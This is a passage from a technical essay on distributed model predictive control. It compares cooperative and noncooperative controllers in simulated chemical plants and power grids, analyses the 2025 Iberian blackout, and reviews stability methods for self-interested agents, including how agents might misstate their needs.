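The largest improvement came when the controllers exchanged plans but kept their own objectives. This noncooperative control had about one fortieth the control cost of decentralized control, eliminating 98% of the decentralized scheme's excess over centralized control. The improvement was probably so large because decentralized controllers ignore the recycle stream, whose flow is more than seven times that of the fresh feed.

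In Venkat's mathematical example, exchanging plans made almost no difference, so the benefit varies from plant to plant. On a plant like the one with two reactors and a separator, owners who refused a common objective could still gain a lot by publishing their plans.

The common objective reduces the remaining excess. One cooperative iterate cuts it by about half, from 2.93 to 1.36, and ten iterates bring it down to 0.18. Running ten iterates requires ten exchanges in every 0.1-second sample.

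These figures describe one response of one simulated plant, and the ranking of noncooperative control in particular does not generalize. In *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control*, Venkat, Rawlings and Wright (2005) tested an earlier version of the cooperative method on a plant with seven inputs, seven outputs and two controllers. When the controllers exchanged plans but kept their local objectives, the plans had not converged after 100 iterations and the closed loop was unstable. The cooperative controllers stabilized the plant with one iteration per sample and performed about as well as centralized control. In one sample they examined closely, the noncooperative objective value kept oscillating between iterations, while the cooperative objective value fell steadily towards the centralized one.

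### A limit that the controllers share

Convergence to the centralized optimum assumes that each controller's inputs have their own limits, such as the maximum opening of a valve. Units that draw on the same scarce resource also have a joint limit, so the amount available to one depends on what the others take. Stewart and colleagues show that the basic method stays stable in this case but can fail to reach the optimum.

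Suppose that two units draw steam from a boiler that can supply 10 units. Each would ideally use 8, and a shortage does three times as much damage in the second unit. The common cost is

(u₁ − 8)² + 3(u₂ − 8)², with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10.

Both controllers start at zero and move halfway to their proposals in each round. In the first round, each proposes 8 and they move to (4, 4). Each then has 6 units available, proposes 6, and they move to (5, 5), which puts the boiler at its limit. Neither controller can take more while the other holds 5, and taking less would raise the common cost, so both resubmit their current plans and the exchange stops.

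The cost at (5, 5) is 36. The best division, (3.5, 6.5), has a cost of 27, but reaching it requires one unit to give up steam at the same time as the other takes it. A controller that changes only its own input cannot make this move. The result also depends on the starting point, because controllers that started at (8, 2) would stay there, where the cost is 108.

Averaging does protect the boiler. Each proposal stays within the limit if the other controller stays where it is, and a weighted average of joint plans that satisfy a convex limit also satisfies it. Without averaging, if both controllers had jumped to 6 in the second round, they would have demanded 12 together. The common cost still never rises, so the stability proof still applies. Pannocchia's encyclopedia entry, *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, calls the situation harmless for stability and robustness, though perhaps unacceptable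 for performance.

Stewart and colleagues solve this by letting several controllers plan the inputs that the joint limit connects. Both controllers now plan both steam flows, while each still plans its other inputs alone. Either controller can then propose moving 1.5 units of steam from the first unit to the second, and their exchange again converges to the centralized optimum.

This works best when each joint limit involves only a few inputs. If a hundred agents draw on one resource, all hundred controllers have to plan every agent's use of it, so each solves something close to the centralized problem for that resource. If the agents have different owners, each owner would also have to let the others' controllers help decide how much it receives.

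Pannocchia's entry also points to a group of methods that includes dual decomposition, which in effect puts a price on the resource and adjusts it until demand fits the supply. In the steam example, a price of 9 per unit leads the two controllers to choose 3.5 and 6.5 without planning each other's use. But if the price is still at 6, they would choose 5 and 7 and overload the boiler. Stewart and colleagues make this point about a related method with a central coordinator, which must converge before it produces a plan the plant can use, whereas their own method can stop after any round.

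Limits on temperatures, levels or other outputs can cause the same trouble even when they concern only one unit, because other controllers' inputs also affect that unit. According to Pannocchia's entry, each controller then has to respect the limits of every unit it influences, and the exchange may again stop short of the optimum.

### What the guarantee assumes

The stability proof places no condition on the coupling, but it requires each controller to know how its inputs affect every other unit and how heavily the objective penalizes the resulting deviations there. Farina and Scattolini point out that the method requires every subsystem to know the dynamics of the whole system. A summary of Stewart's research, also titled *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, adds that every controller must receive the plans of all the others after each iteration. In some plants, this takes more communication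 than centralized control would.

Researchers have reduced some of these demands for linear systems. Pannocchia's entry describes a version in which each controller considers only the units that its inputs affect and still finds the same solution. *A Divide and Conquer Approach to Cooperative Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Kong, Longo and colleagues, 2017) regroups the plant's variables according to which controller's input drives them. If each controller can stabilize its own group, the terms that connect the groups fade as the plant settles, and the controllers can leave those terms out of their optimizations. They can then work in parallel with no rounds of exchange and only part of the information about the other units. The guarantee holds only if the engineers choose local costs that satisfy certain conditions.

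The proof also assumes that the controllers are synchronized, because its averaging argument requires every proposal to start from the same joint plan. If one controller responds to an older plan, the combined result is no longer an average of options known to be at least as good as the current plan.

Finally, every controller must minimize the agreed objective and apply the plan it announced. If a controller misreports its plan or its costs, the proof no longer applies.

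These assumptions are easiest to satisfy inside one company. Venkat and colleagues observed that different organizations often own different parts of a network, which makes it impractical to share the extensive information that centralized control requires. They recommended cooperative control partly for this situation. It lets each organization keep its own controller, but every controller still requires the others' models and objectives in some form, so the owners must disclose some information to one another.

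Small errors are less of a concern. According to Pannocchia's entry, well-designed cooperative control tolerates disturbances and measurement errors as well as centralized control does.

### Nonlinear systems

Most real plants are nonlinear. Stewart and colleagues approximated their reactors with a linear model that is accurate near normal operation. When the controllers use a nonlinear model instead, V may no longer be convex, and an average of two good proposals can be worse than either.

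Two pumps that run inefficiently at part load show how this happens. Together they should supply a flow of 1, and each can run at any rate from 0 to 1. The common cost is

10(u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + 24[u₁(1 − u₁) + u₂(1 − u₂)],

where the second term penalizes part load. With both pumps off, the cost is 10. Each controller proposes to run its own pump at full rate, which would bring the cost to zero if the other pump stayed off. When both move halfway, the pumps supply the right total at half load each, and the cost rises to 12. The inequality that convexity provided has failed, and the stability proof fails with it.

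Pannocchia's entry describes a repair that Stewart and other colleagues proposed in 2011. The controllers check whether the combined proposal lowers the common cost. If it doesn't, they discard the least effective individual proposal and check again, until it does. In the pump example, they would discard one of the two equally good proposals and run a single pump. The common cost then falls from round to round, as it does in the linear case, but the controllers may settle on a plan that is the best among similar plans but not the best overall. Pannocchia's entry lists finding global optima among the problems still open in 2019.

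Later guarantees for nonlinear systems tend to require conditions that the linear theory does not. *Sensitivity-Based Distributed Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems under Inexact Optimization* (2024) proves stability if the controllers complete a minimum number of iterates per sample and start with plans close enough to the solution, whereas any number of iterates is enough in the linear theory. *Decentralized Real-Time Iterations for Distributed NMPC* (2024) allows very few iterates, but its proof requires the controllers to start near a global optimum. Its simulations were also stable when the controllers settled at local optima, although no proof then covered that case.

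The convergence proof in *Distributed Optimal Consensus of Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still assumes a cost that is convex in the planned inputs, though the paper acknowledges that nonlinear systems do not easily satisfy this condition in practice.

Some stability guarantees for nonlinear systems now cover limits that agents must satisfy jointly. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2025), in *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Cooperation of Multi-Agent Systems*, prove stability for nonlinear agents that share an objective and must, for example, avoid collisions or stay within communication range. The agents work out a joint solution as they go, without having it specified in advance. The paper demonstrates this in simulations of satellites, quadrotors and vehicles in a narrow passage. However, these agents affect one another only through the shared objective and limits,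 whereas in the reactor plant one agent's action physically changes another's state. The theory also assumes that messages arrive immediately and without loss.

*Asynchronous Sensitivity-Based Distributed NMPC* (2026) presents a method that lets controllers iterate within a sample without waiting for each other, although the samples themselves must still be synchronized. The proof does not need the optimization error to fall in every round. Earlier experiments had shown that asynchronous methods could work in practice, but guarantees for nonconvex problems were largely missing.

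*Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026) addresses systems in which agents can join or leave at any time and communicate only with their neighbours. The method guarantees that the agents remain safe and can always find a plan that respects their limits, but this does not imply that they reach the centralized optimum.

Some of these methods have also run on hardware. *An Overview of Sensitivity-Based Distributed Optimization and Model Predictive Control* (2025) cites experiments with hovercraft formations and a levitating planar motion system. Both are laboratory systems whose designers could give every controller the same objective.

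## Four power-grid areas responding to one disturbance

Electricity networks have long divided control among separate operators. A network is made up of control areas connected by tie lines, and each area has a controller that adjusts that area's generation. *Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control* (Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues, 2008) uses simulations to compare model predictive controllers that share a common objective with ones that exchange plans but keep their local objectives.

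### How an area balances supply and demand

The generators in an alternating-current network turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is normally 60 Hz in this model. If demand rises, the generators slow down and the frequency falls until generation catches up. The model treats all the generators in an area as one, and its equation for each area is

M × (rate of change of f) = generation − demand − outflow − D × f.

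Here f is the deviation of the frequency from 60 Hz. Generation, demand and the outflow over tie lines are also deviations from their normal values. M is the inertia of the rotating machines, and D is how much demand drops when the frequency drops.

Tie lines couple the areas because the flow over each line changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the frequencies at its two ends. If demand rises in area 2, the frequency there falls and more power flows in from area 1, where the frequency then falls too.

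A governor on each generator opens the steam valve further when the frequency falls. Governors limit the drop, but they react in every area, regardless of where demand rose. Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues give parameters for two areas in a longer version of the paper, released in 2006 under the same title. With these parameters, governors alone would leave area 1 supplying about two thirds of area 2's extra power.

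Automatic generation control (AGC) corrects this by adjusting each area's generation setpoint until the frequency returns to normal and the tie lines carry their scheduled flows. Meeting both targets requires each area's generation to cover its own change in demand.

### Two areas

In the first simulation, demand in area 2 rises by 25%. Controller 1 has to restore the frequency in area 1, and controller 2 has to restore the tie-line flow. If both succeed, the frequency in area 2 also returns to normal. Area 2 must raise its setpoint by 0.25 on the model's scale, close to the limit of 0.3.

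Standard AGC first raises generation in both areas. Area 1's extra power then flows over the tie line, and the flow takes more than 400 seconds to return to its scheduled value. Under centralized or cooperative MPC, the return takes about 100 seconds. With either kind of objective, the distributed MPC controllers first lower generation in area 1 and sharply raise it in area 2.

The table gives the control cost in this simulation and in the two that follow, as a percentage above centralized control.

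| Arrangement | Two areas | Four areas | Two areas with a tie-line device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, five iterates | about 0% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Cooperative, one iterate | 0.3% | 26% | 28% |
| Noncooperative | 18% | grows without limit | 211% |
| Standard AGC | about 190% | not compared | not compared |

With two areas, noncooperative control is stable but scores nearly 18% worse on the control objective than cooperative control after one iterate. It achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement over standard AGC, so in this case most of the benefit doesn't require the areas to share an objective. Venkat and colleagues attribute the advantage of both MPC arrangements to their ability to handle the limits on the setpoints.

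### Four areas

In the second network, tie lines connect the four areas in a chain, in order from area 1 to area 4. Five seconds into the simulation, demand rises by 25% in area 2 and falls by 25% in area 3. The controllers measure the network every second and plan 20 actions ahead. They can move their setpoints by up to 0.5, twice the change that either disturbed area needs.

This disturbance would do little lasting harm if all four controllers left their setpoints alone. The network is stable without the controllers, and the two changes in demand cancel out. According to the model's equations, the frequency would return to normal and the power that area 3 no longer used would flow to area 2. Only the flow between those two areas would remain off its scheduled value.

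Under noncooperative control, the setpoints in areas 2 and 3 instead switched repeatedly between their upper and lower limits, and the network was unstable. More rounds of communication would not have helped, because the controllers already exchanged plans until the plans converged, an arrangement Venkat and colleagues call communication-based MPC. The controllers of the chemical plant with swapped outputs failed in the same way, converging on plans that destabilized the plant.

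The local objectives help explain the conflict. Each controller's objective includes its own area's frequency. The objectives of controllers two, three and four also include the flow on the line to the previous area in the chain, so only controller three's objective includes the flow between areas 2 and 3. Controller two could meet its own targets while area 2 kept importing area 3's surplus. Controller three has to end that flow and can do so only by cutting generation, which leaves area 2 short of power. Controller two must then respond, which changes the flow that controller three must correct. Such a conflict doesn't always produce growing swings, because the result also depends on how quickly each area's generation responds and on the weights in the objectives.

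With a common objective, exchanging plans once per sample (one iterate) stabilized the network, although exchanging them to convergence under local objectives had not. This agrees with the stability proof for cooperative control, which holds for any number of iterates. Performance was within 26% of centralized control with one iterate per sample and within 4% with five.

Venkat and colleagues also made the four-area network unstable without control and changed demand by 15% in each of the same two areas. A variant of the cooperative method stabilized the network and came within 13% of the centralized cost after one iteration and within 1.5% after five.

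### A device that moves power between areas

The third simulation returns to two areas and adds a device that adjusts the tie line's impedance to change how much power the line carries. Area 1 operates the device. Demand rises by 25% in both areas at the same time, so neither has power to spare.

Generation takes time to respond, while the device acts immediately but produces no power. In the model, it appears in the two areas' equations with opposite signs, so whatever it adds to one area it takes from the other. At its limit, it can move power equal to nearly four fifths of one area's extra demand. Controller 1's local objective includes the frequency in area 1 and the phase difference between the areas, but it gives no weight to the frequency in area 2, so it doesn't measure the shortage that the device can cause there.

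Noncooperative control stabilized this network, but with strong oscillations, and recovery took nearly 400 seconds. With cooperative control limited to one iteration, the network recovered in less than 80 seconds. The cost function under noncooperative control was 18% higher than under centralized control without the device, and 211% higher with it. The two simulations also differ in their parameters and disturbances, so the device may not account for all of the increase. Still, a fast-acting device that helps control one area can quickly disturb its neighbour.

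### What the common objective required

In each comparison, the noncooperative and cooperative controllers ran the same network, faced the same disturbance and could exchange plans. The difference in results therefore comes from what they minimized. But as in the reactor plant, the cooperative controllers also needed each other's models and objectives.

The simulations provide little evidence about how close real grids are to this kind of instability. Venkat and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the changes in demand to make the setpoint limits matter. After a real change of 25%, operators would curtail AGC and start emergency measures such as disconnecting customers. The model is also linear, an approximation that engineers normally use for small disturbances. Venkat and colleagues propose distributed MPC as a way to rethink AGC for future grids, so their results aren't evidence that any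 grid operator runs AGC this way.

### The Iberian blackout

Separately operated equipment brought down a real grid on 28 April 2025, cutting power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout had no single root cause and was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

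*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that voltage depends on reactive power, a measure of the energy that flows back and forth between equipment and an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and may produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power cannot travel far without causing large voltage differences, so operators have to control voltage locally.

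The grid oscillated twice before the collapse, at 12:03 and 12:19. To damp the oscillations, operators reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died down, but the extra lines and lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded. With fewer reactors connected as well, the voltage rose, though it was still within the operating range.

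From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW within 48 seconds, and the voltage climbed further. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected, and another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces within about two seconds. Spain and Portugal then fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and the remaining connections to France opened.

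### Rules that made each plant a risk to the next

Rules for individual plants contributed heavily to this sequence. Conventional power stations in Spain had to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, but renewable plants had to operate at a fixed power factor, keeping their reactive power in a constant ratio to their useful output. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, traces the fixed power factor requirement to a 2014 royal decree.

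*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes the rule's effect in the final minute. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of useful power. When the renewable plants cut their output by 500 MW, they therefore absorbed about 100 megavars (MVAr) less reactive power. The voltage was already rising, and the plants needed to absorb more to limit it. Changes in schedules and market signals can cause such cuts, and no rule limited how fast these plants could make them.

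Protective relays then spread the problem. A relay disconnects a plant when the voltage is high enough to threaten its equipment, which is sensible for the plant's owner. But the generation lost near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, more absorption than the grid had lost through the entire 500 MW reduction. Its disconnection raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays disconnected them in turn. Such a cascade continues as long as each disconnection pushes the voltage at another plant past its relay's threshold.

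Those margins were small. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's findings, reports that Spanish rules let the 400 kV network reach 435 kV, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. Some plants had relays set to disconnect them below the voltage they were required to withstand, or without the delay needed to ride out a brief rise. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the transmission voltage was only 417.9 kV. Albustami and Taha point out that a relay may measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, which can differ from the transmission voltage that operators monitor.

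Several large conventional plants also fell short, reaching their required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and the rules attached no economic consequence to this. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch each reactor by hand. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

The owners of the renewable plants had not chosen the fixed power factor. SolarPower Europe's *Joint Statement* (2025), an industry document, says that the law did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control at the time. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, says that the Spanish grid operator had already identified the shortfall and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Part of the failure therefore lay in a rule that every plant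 could follow correctly while the voltage rose out of control.

### How this differs from the simulated failure

In the four-area simulation, controllers planned ahead and kept responding to each other, and their setpoints swung from one limit to the other. The Spanish renewable plants did not plan ahead, and their reactive power did not respond to voltage before a relay disconnected a plant. The resulting voltage deviation grew in one direction and became irreversible within seconds. Automatic generation control (AGC), by contrast, regulates frequency and tie-line flows.

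The remedies differ too. ENTSO-E calls for closer coordination between generators and grid operators, but its panel's main recommendation for the plants is that they respond to the voltage wherever possible, absorbing more reactive power when it is high. They can do this without a common objective or an exchange of plans. When voltages are high across a region, a plant that lowers its own voltage also helps its neighbours. In the four-area network, by contrast, controller three could correct its tie-line flow only by leaving area 2 short of power.

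The simulations include nothing like the operators' response to the oscillations. The operators followed an agreed French and Spanish protocol. Their actions damped the oscillations, as intended, but caused trouble by also raising the voltage. The emergency plans had a similar weakness. They disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but losing demand can push the voltage up further.

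Spain changed its rules in June 2025. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that by late October 2026 the operator had enabled 15 GW of renewable capacity to control voltage, over 46% of the 32.5 GW that could do so. About 5 GW of this had joined in the previous three months. Britain and Portugal already used renewables this way before the blackout.

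Plants that respond to voltage also create new feedback loops, which need careful tuning. According to Bialek, the first oscillation on the day of the blackout came from the controls of a renewable plant. He adds that engineers still do not fully understand grids with many interacting inverters, the electronic devices that connect wind and solar plants to the network. In 2021, voltage oscillations appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason in northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate. Testing one plant's voltage control in isolation could miss an interaction of this kind.

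## Stable control when each party keeps its own objective

A common objective stabilized the simulated power grid, but rival owners may refuse to reveal their costs or to accept losses for someone else's benefit. Several methods from control theory let each owner keep its own objective but restrict, for example, how strongly an agent reacts or how far it departs from a plan.

### A limit on how strongly each part reacts

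The small-gain condition lets two owners confirm that their parts will stay stable when joined, using one number from each owner. That number is the part's gain, the largest factor by which the part and its controller together can amplify what reaches them from the other part. If each part is stable alone and the product of the two gains is below 1, the joined system is stable.

Suppose that two plants have deviations x₁ and x₂, which change at each step according to

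x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂.

If x₂ stayed at 1, x₁ would settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is plant one's gain. Plant two's gain is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The product of the two gains is 0.6, so a disturbance that travels once around the loop returns at no more than 60% of its original size. The joined plants are stable, and deviations eventually shrink by about 6% per step. If plant one's owner doubles its sensitivity to plant two, from 0.3 to 0.6, the product becomes 1.2 and deviations grow by about 3% per step.

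A system can also be stable without meeting the condition. If a rise in x₁ lowers x₂ instead of raising it, so that 0.2 becomes −0.2, the plants are stable even with a product of 1.2, because their effects on each other tend to cancel. But the loop becomes unstable if plant one's effect reaches plant two 17 or more steps late. A product below 1 keeps the loop stable however long the delay is, because delaying an effect doesn't amplify it.

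The limit tightens as more agents join. If each of N identical agents reacts to every other with a gain of g, then (N − 1)g must be below 1. With eleven agents, for example, g must be below 0.1. On the shared link, each agent's best response offsets half of the others' excess, so g is 1/2 and the condition holds for at most two agents. Two was also the largest number of agents that could safely jump all the way to their best responses. The owners must also agree on how to divide the permitted gain, and any owner who retunes a controller must stay within their share.

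### Announced plans with a tolerance

Neighbours can accommodate an agent more easily if they know roughly what it will do. In *Distributed non-cooperative MPC with neighbor-to-neighbor communication*, Farina and Scattolini limit how far each subsystem may depart from a path it has announced. They cite a 2007 method by Dunbar for continuous-time systems. Its controllers, like theirs, exchange information only with neighbours and without repeated rounds.

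Each controller sends its neighbours a planned path for its own state over the planning horizon. The neighbours treat that path as a known influence and any departure from it as a disturbance of limited size. At every sample, the controller chooses the plan that best serves its local objective while staying within a permitted band around the path. It applies the plan's first action plus a fixed correction for errors, then sends its neighbours one new value that extends the path by a step. It never changes the values it has already sent, and it needs no model of its neighbours' plants.

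Each plant's band must be wide enough to absorb the deviations that the other plant's band allows. Take the two plants with gains of 0.6 and 1, and suppose plant one may depart from its announced path by up to 1 and plant two by up to 1.2. Plant two's departures can then push plant one off course by up to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which leaves plant one 0.28 of its band for changes to its own plan. Plant one's departures can push plant two off course by up to 1, which leaves plant two 0.2. If the product of the gains were 1.2, no pair of bands would work, because widening one band would require widening the other, which would in turn require widening the first by 1.2 times the original amount.

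Farina and Scattolini proved that the whole system converges to its target if suitable bands exist and the starting plans satisfy all the limits. The fixed corrections must also stabilize each subsystem alone and all of them together. The penalties on the final states must satisfy a joint condition, so the owners are not entirely free to choose their objectives.

In a simulation with two subsystems, the method performed nearly as well as centralized control, but it was conservative. At the start, one controller's planned input was already at its tightened limit, while the input it applied was far from the actual limit. The controller was reserving capacity for deviations that its neighbour might never make.

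Farina, Betti and colleagues, in *A review on distributed predictive control*, describe this as planning for the worst case and note that it cannot guarantee the best overall result. They add that an unexpectedly large disturbance can make the announced starting paths unusable, so that all the subsystems need new ones. The simplest solution is to keep a centralized controller on standby, which they call a "hidden" supervisor, but this removes much of the reason for distributing control. Two alternatives let neighbours work out new paths through repeated exchanges.

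### Planning in turn

Some agents affect each other only through shared limits. For example, vehicles may have to keep a minimum distance from each other, but one vehicle's steering doesn't move another. Richards and How proposed a method in which such agents plan one after another. *A distributed NMPC scheme without stabilizing terminal constraints*, by Grüne and Worthmann, explains why the method works and what its drawbacks are.

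In each sample, the agents plan in a fixed order. Each agent chooses the plan that is best for itself among those compatible with the new plans of the agents before it and the previous plans of the agents after it. Once the last agent has planned, all the agents apply the first actions of their plans. The last agent has checked its plan against all the other agents' new plans, so the limits hold if every agent has found a compatible plan.

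Each agent has at least one compatible plan, the rest of its previous one, because the agents ahead of it had to leave room for that. This remainder is one step too short, so the method also requires every plan to end in a safe region around the agent's target, where a simple controller can hold the agent. All the agents must be able to occupy their regions at once without breaking a limit.

This fallback also makes the system stable. With a suitable final penalty, an agent that continues its old plan lowers the value of its own objective at every sample, and no other agent can prevent it from continuing that plan. Each local objective can therefore serve as a Lyapunov function for its own agent. This argument did not apply to the chemical plants, where one controller's best response could raise the value of another's objective.

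The guarantee requires agents to wait, since the last one can't start until all the others have finished. They must also begin with a complete set of compatible plans that reach the safe regions, so they have to settle every foreseeable conflict before any of them moves. Grüne and Worthmann show that agents can do without the safe regions if each can approach its target quickly enough. In their simulations of agents moving in a plane, short horizons were enough without these regions, and the agents resolved conflicts as these came within their horizon.

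When agents plan in turn, they also keep whatever division they start with. In the earlier boiler example, each plant unit would ideally use 8 of the 10 units of steam, and a shortage does three times as much damage in the second as in the first. If the starting plan gives 8 to the first and 2 to the second, that division never changes, just as it didn't when the controllers shared an objective.

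### Prices on a shared limit

Dual decomposition can move steam to where it is worth more without any party revealing its cost function. A coordinator announces a price p per unit, each controller adds the charge to its local objective and reports how much it would use, and the coordinator raises the price if total demand exceeds the limit. In the boiler example, the first unit's demand is 8 − p/2 and the second's is 8 − p/6, so total demand equals the limit when p = 9.

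The coordinator doesn't know this and has to find the price by trial. Suppose it starts at zero and raises the price by 1 for every unit of excess demand. The price goes from 0 to 6, 8 and 8.67, and demand goes from 16 to 12, 10.67 and 10.22. The error shrinks to a third of its previous size each round, but all of these plans overload the boiler, so the coordinator can't safely stop early.

One remedy is to aim for less than the full capacity. With a target of 9.5, three price changes bring demand down to 9.74, which the boiler can supply. But this leaves half a unit of steam unused even when the rounds converge. Another remedy is to start from a price that is certainly too high. From 15, the price falls to 11 and then 9.67, and demand approaches the limit from below.

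The coordinator creates its own feedback loop by adjusting the price in response to excess demand, and it can destabilize that loop by adjusting too much. In this example, the price converges only if the coordinator changes it by less than 3 per unit of excess demand. With larger changes, the price overshoots by more in every round. As additional price-sensitive agents join, total demand responds more strongly to the price, so the limit falls below 3.

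The agents keep their own objectives in this method, yet the result minimizes the sum of their costs if those costs are convex and all measured in the same unit as the price. Inside one company, the price can be just a number in a calculation. If the units have separate owners, the first unit's owner may question having to accept 3.5 units of steam when the unit would ideally use 8.

### Bargaining over the plan

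Bargaining starts from what each owner would get without a deal. In the solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback, so no party does worse than it would without a deal.

Suppose the two steam users will take 5 units each if they can't agree. The first user then has a cost of 9 and the second 27. Moving to the best division, 3.5 and 6.5, raises the first user's cost by 11.25 and lowers the second's by 20.25. The first user will refuse unless the second compensates it. Nash's solution splits the net benefit of 9 equally, so the second user pays the first 15.75 and each ends up 4.5 better off. If payments are impossible, they stay at 5 each, because any other division of the 10 units makes one of them worse off.

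This determines how to divide the benefits of cooperating, which an equally weighted common objective did not do on the shared link. It requires the owners to know one another's fallback costs and to have some way to enforce the deal.

Bargaining alone doesn't make a system stable. Controllers that bargain afresh at every sample compare forecasts, and both could forecast a gain from a sequence of actions that makes the plant diverge later. If bargaining fails, the controllers fall back on noncooperative control, which may also leave the plant unstable. Any plan they agree to must therefore meet a separate stability condition, and the fallback must itself be stable.

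### When selfish predictive controllers are stable

The work on chemical plants provided no general guarantee of stability when controllers exchange plans but each pursues its own objective. Since 2022, control theorists have worked out several guarantees for this kind of control, which they call receding-horizon games. These games may include limits that the controllers share.

*Receding Horizon Games with Coupling Constraints for Demand-Side Management* (Hall, Belgioioso and colleagues, 2022) proves a form of stability for self-interested energy users who share grid limits. The proof requires the users' game to have a potential. The game on the shared link has one, but few sets of independently chosen objectives do.

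A later paper, *Stability Certificates for Receding Horizon Games* (Hall, Liao-McPherson and colleagues, 2024), drops this requirement. It treats the plant and the agents' joint planning as two parts of a loop and uses a generalization of the small-gain condition. The plant must be stable without control, and the game must be "strongly monotone", which roughly means that each agent's marginal costs depend more on its own actions than on the others' actions. Under these conditions, a computer can check whether a matrix inequality has a solution, and if it does, the closed loop is stable.

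One of their examples shows why such a check is necessary. Two agents each control a separate plant whose deviations would die out without control, and the agents affect each other only through the cost of their inputs. The closed loop was unstable when each agent put a weight of 20 on one of its deviations, but stable when those weights were reduced to 1. Planning further ahead did not help, although it often does for a single MPC controller.

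Hall and colleagues therefore advise agents to put less weight on their own deviations, or to make their own plants settle faster. An owner who wants tight control has to give some of it up. If the plants are physically separate, each owner can test its own plant, but the test needs a constant that depends on everyone's costs. The test is also conservative, since some systems that fail it are stable in simulation. In one system that passed, three households with batteries shared a grid connection, and their demand doubled without warning for four hours. The total load stayed within the limit, and the batteries later returned to their usual charge.

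*Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities* (Benenati and Grammatico, 2025) changes the agents' objectives slightly. Each agent adds a penalty on the final state equal to its future cost if everyone continues at equilibrium forever. For linear systems with quadratic costs, this makes the closed loop stable near the target under certain technical conditions, even with limits on states and inputs. To calculate the penalty, the agents need everyone's objectives and a model of the whole system. In a simulated line of vehicles, random errors in the penalty with a variance of 1% of its largest entry changed the path by about 2%.

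They also tried the four-area power network on which noncooperative control had failed. The network did not satisfy their conditions, so they could not use this penalty. A variant, in which each agent predicts that the others will keep reacting to the state of the network, stabilized the network from starting points close enough to the target. From points further away, the added penalty generally increased the share of simulations that converged, but it did not guarantee convergence.

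A third approach lets the agents plan selfishly and corrects their plans only when necessary. Tatarenko and Bemporad add a filter that checks whether the equilibrium plans would reduce a joint measure of deviation by a set percentage. If not, the filter substitutes the closest plans that would do so within the shared limits. Such plans always exist if the plant is stable without control, because holding the inputs at their resting values then meets the requirement.

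An agent could do better by ignoring the filter while it is active, but Tatarenko and Bemporad proved that this potential gain shrinks to zero as the system settles. The gain can be largest when the filter moves the agents away from a shared limit that they were all competing to use. In an example with three agents, the filter intervened only in the first six steps, with corrections falling from 0.50 to 0.03. The method needs a component that can observe the whole system and override every agent, so the owners keep their objectives but give up some control.

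Nonlinear systems have weaker guarantees. *Towards Closed-loop Stability of Nonlinear Receding Horizon Games* (Hall, Dörfler and Faulwasser, 2026) proves that when selfish planners have long enough horizons, the system ends up in a region around a steady equilibrium. Among other conditions, the loss from selfishness must have an upper limit, and the region can be larger when the loss is larger. In two numerical examples, the remaining distance from the equilibrium shrank exponentially as the horizon grew. If the game has several equilibria, the proof assumes that all the agents select the same one, which agents from different developers might not do.

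Owners may care most about disclosing as little as possible. In *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty*, Patra, Jain and Hota (2026) let each agent keep its model and costs private. For each shared limit, every agent broadcasts the most that disturbances could push its use above its plan, and the group subtracts these amounts from the limit. If two steam users shared 10 units and reported 0.3 and 0.5, they would plan to use at most 9.2 in total. The agents also compute an equilibrium in advance and broadcast how much of each limit they use there. The proof covers agents that affect each other only through shared limits. It relies on a potential, which exists here because each agent's cost measures only its own distance from that equilibrium.

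### Misstated needs and broken plans

All of these guarantees assume that agents report honestly and do what they announced. Whether an agent gains by lying depends on the method. In the steam example, suppose the price is used only in the calculation and nobody pays it, and the first unit responds as if a shortage cost it three times as much as it really does. The price then settles at 18 and both units get 5. The first unit's cost falls from 20.25 to 9, while the second's rises from 6.75 to 27 and the total from 27 to 36.

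If the units really pay the price, this exaggeration backfires, raising the first unit's cost, including the payment, from 51.75 to 99. But the first unit can now gain by understating its needs. If it asks for only 2, the second can have the 8 it wants, the apparent shortage disappears and the price falls to zero. The first unit's cost is then 36, well below the 51.75 it would bear if it were honest, and the total damage from the shortage is again 36 instead of 27. With many small users, each has little influence on the price and less to gain from understating its needs.

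In bargaining, a unit can instead obtain a larger payment by overstating the harm of giving up steam, but if it goes too far, there is no deal. In the scheme of Patra and colleagues, an agent that understates its uncertainty leaves more capacity for everyone, including itself, to plan with, while all users share the risk of an overload. When agents plan in turn, one can reserve capacity it doesn't need, and the others must plan around the reservation.

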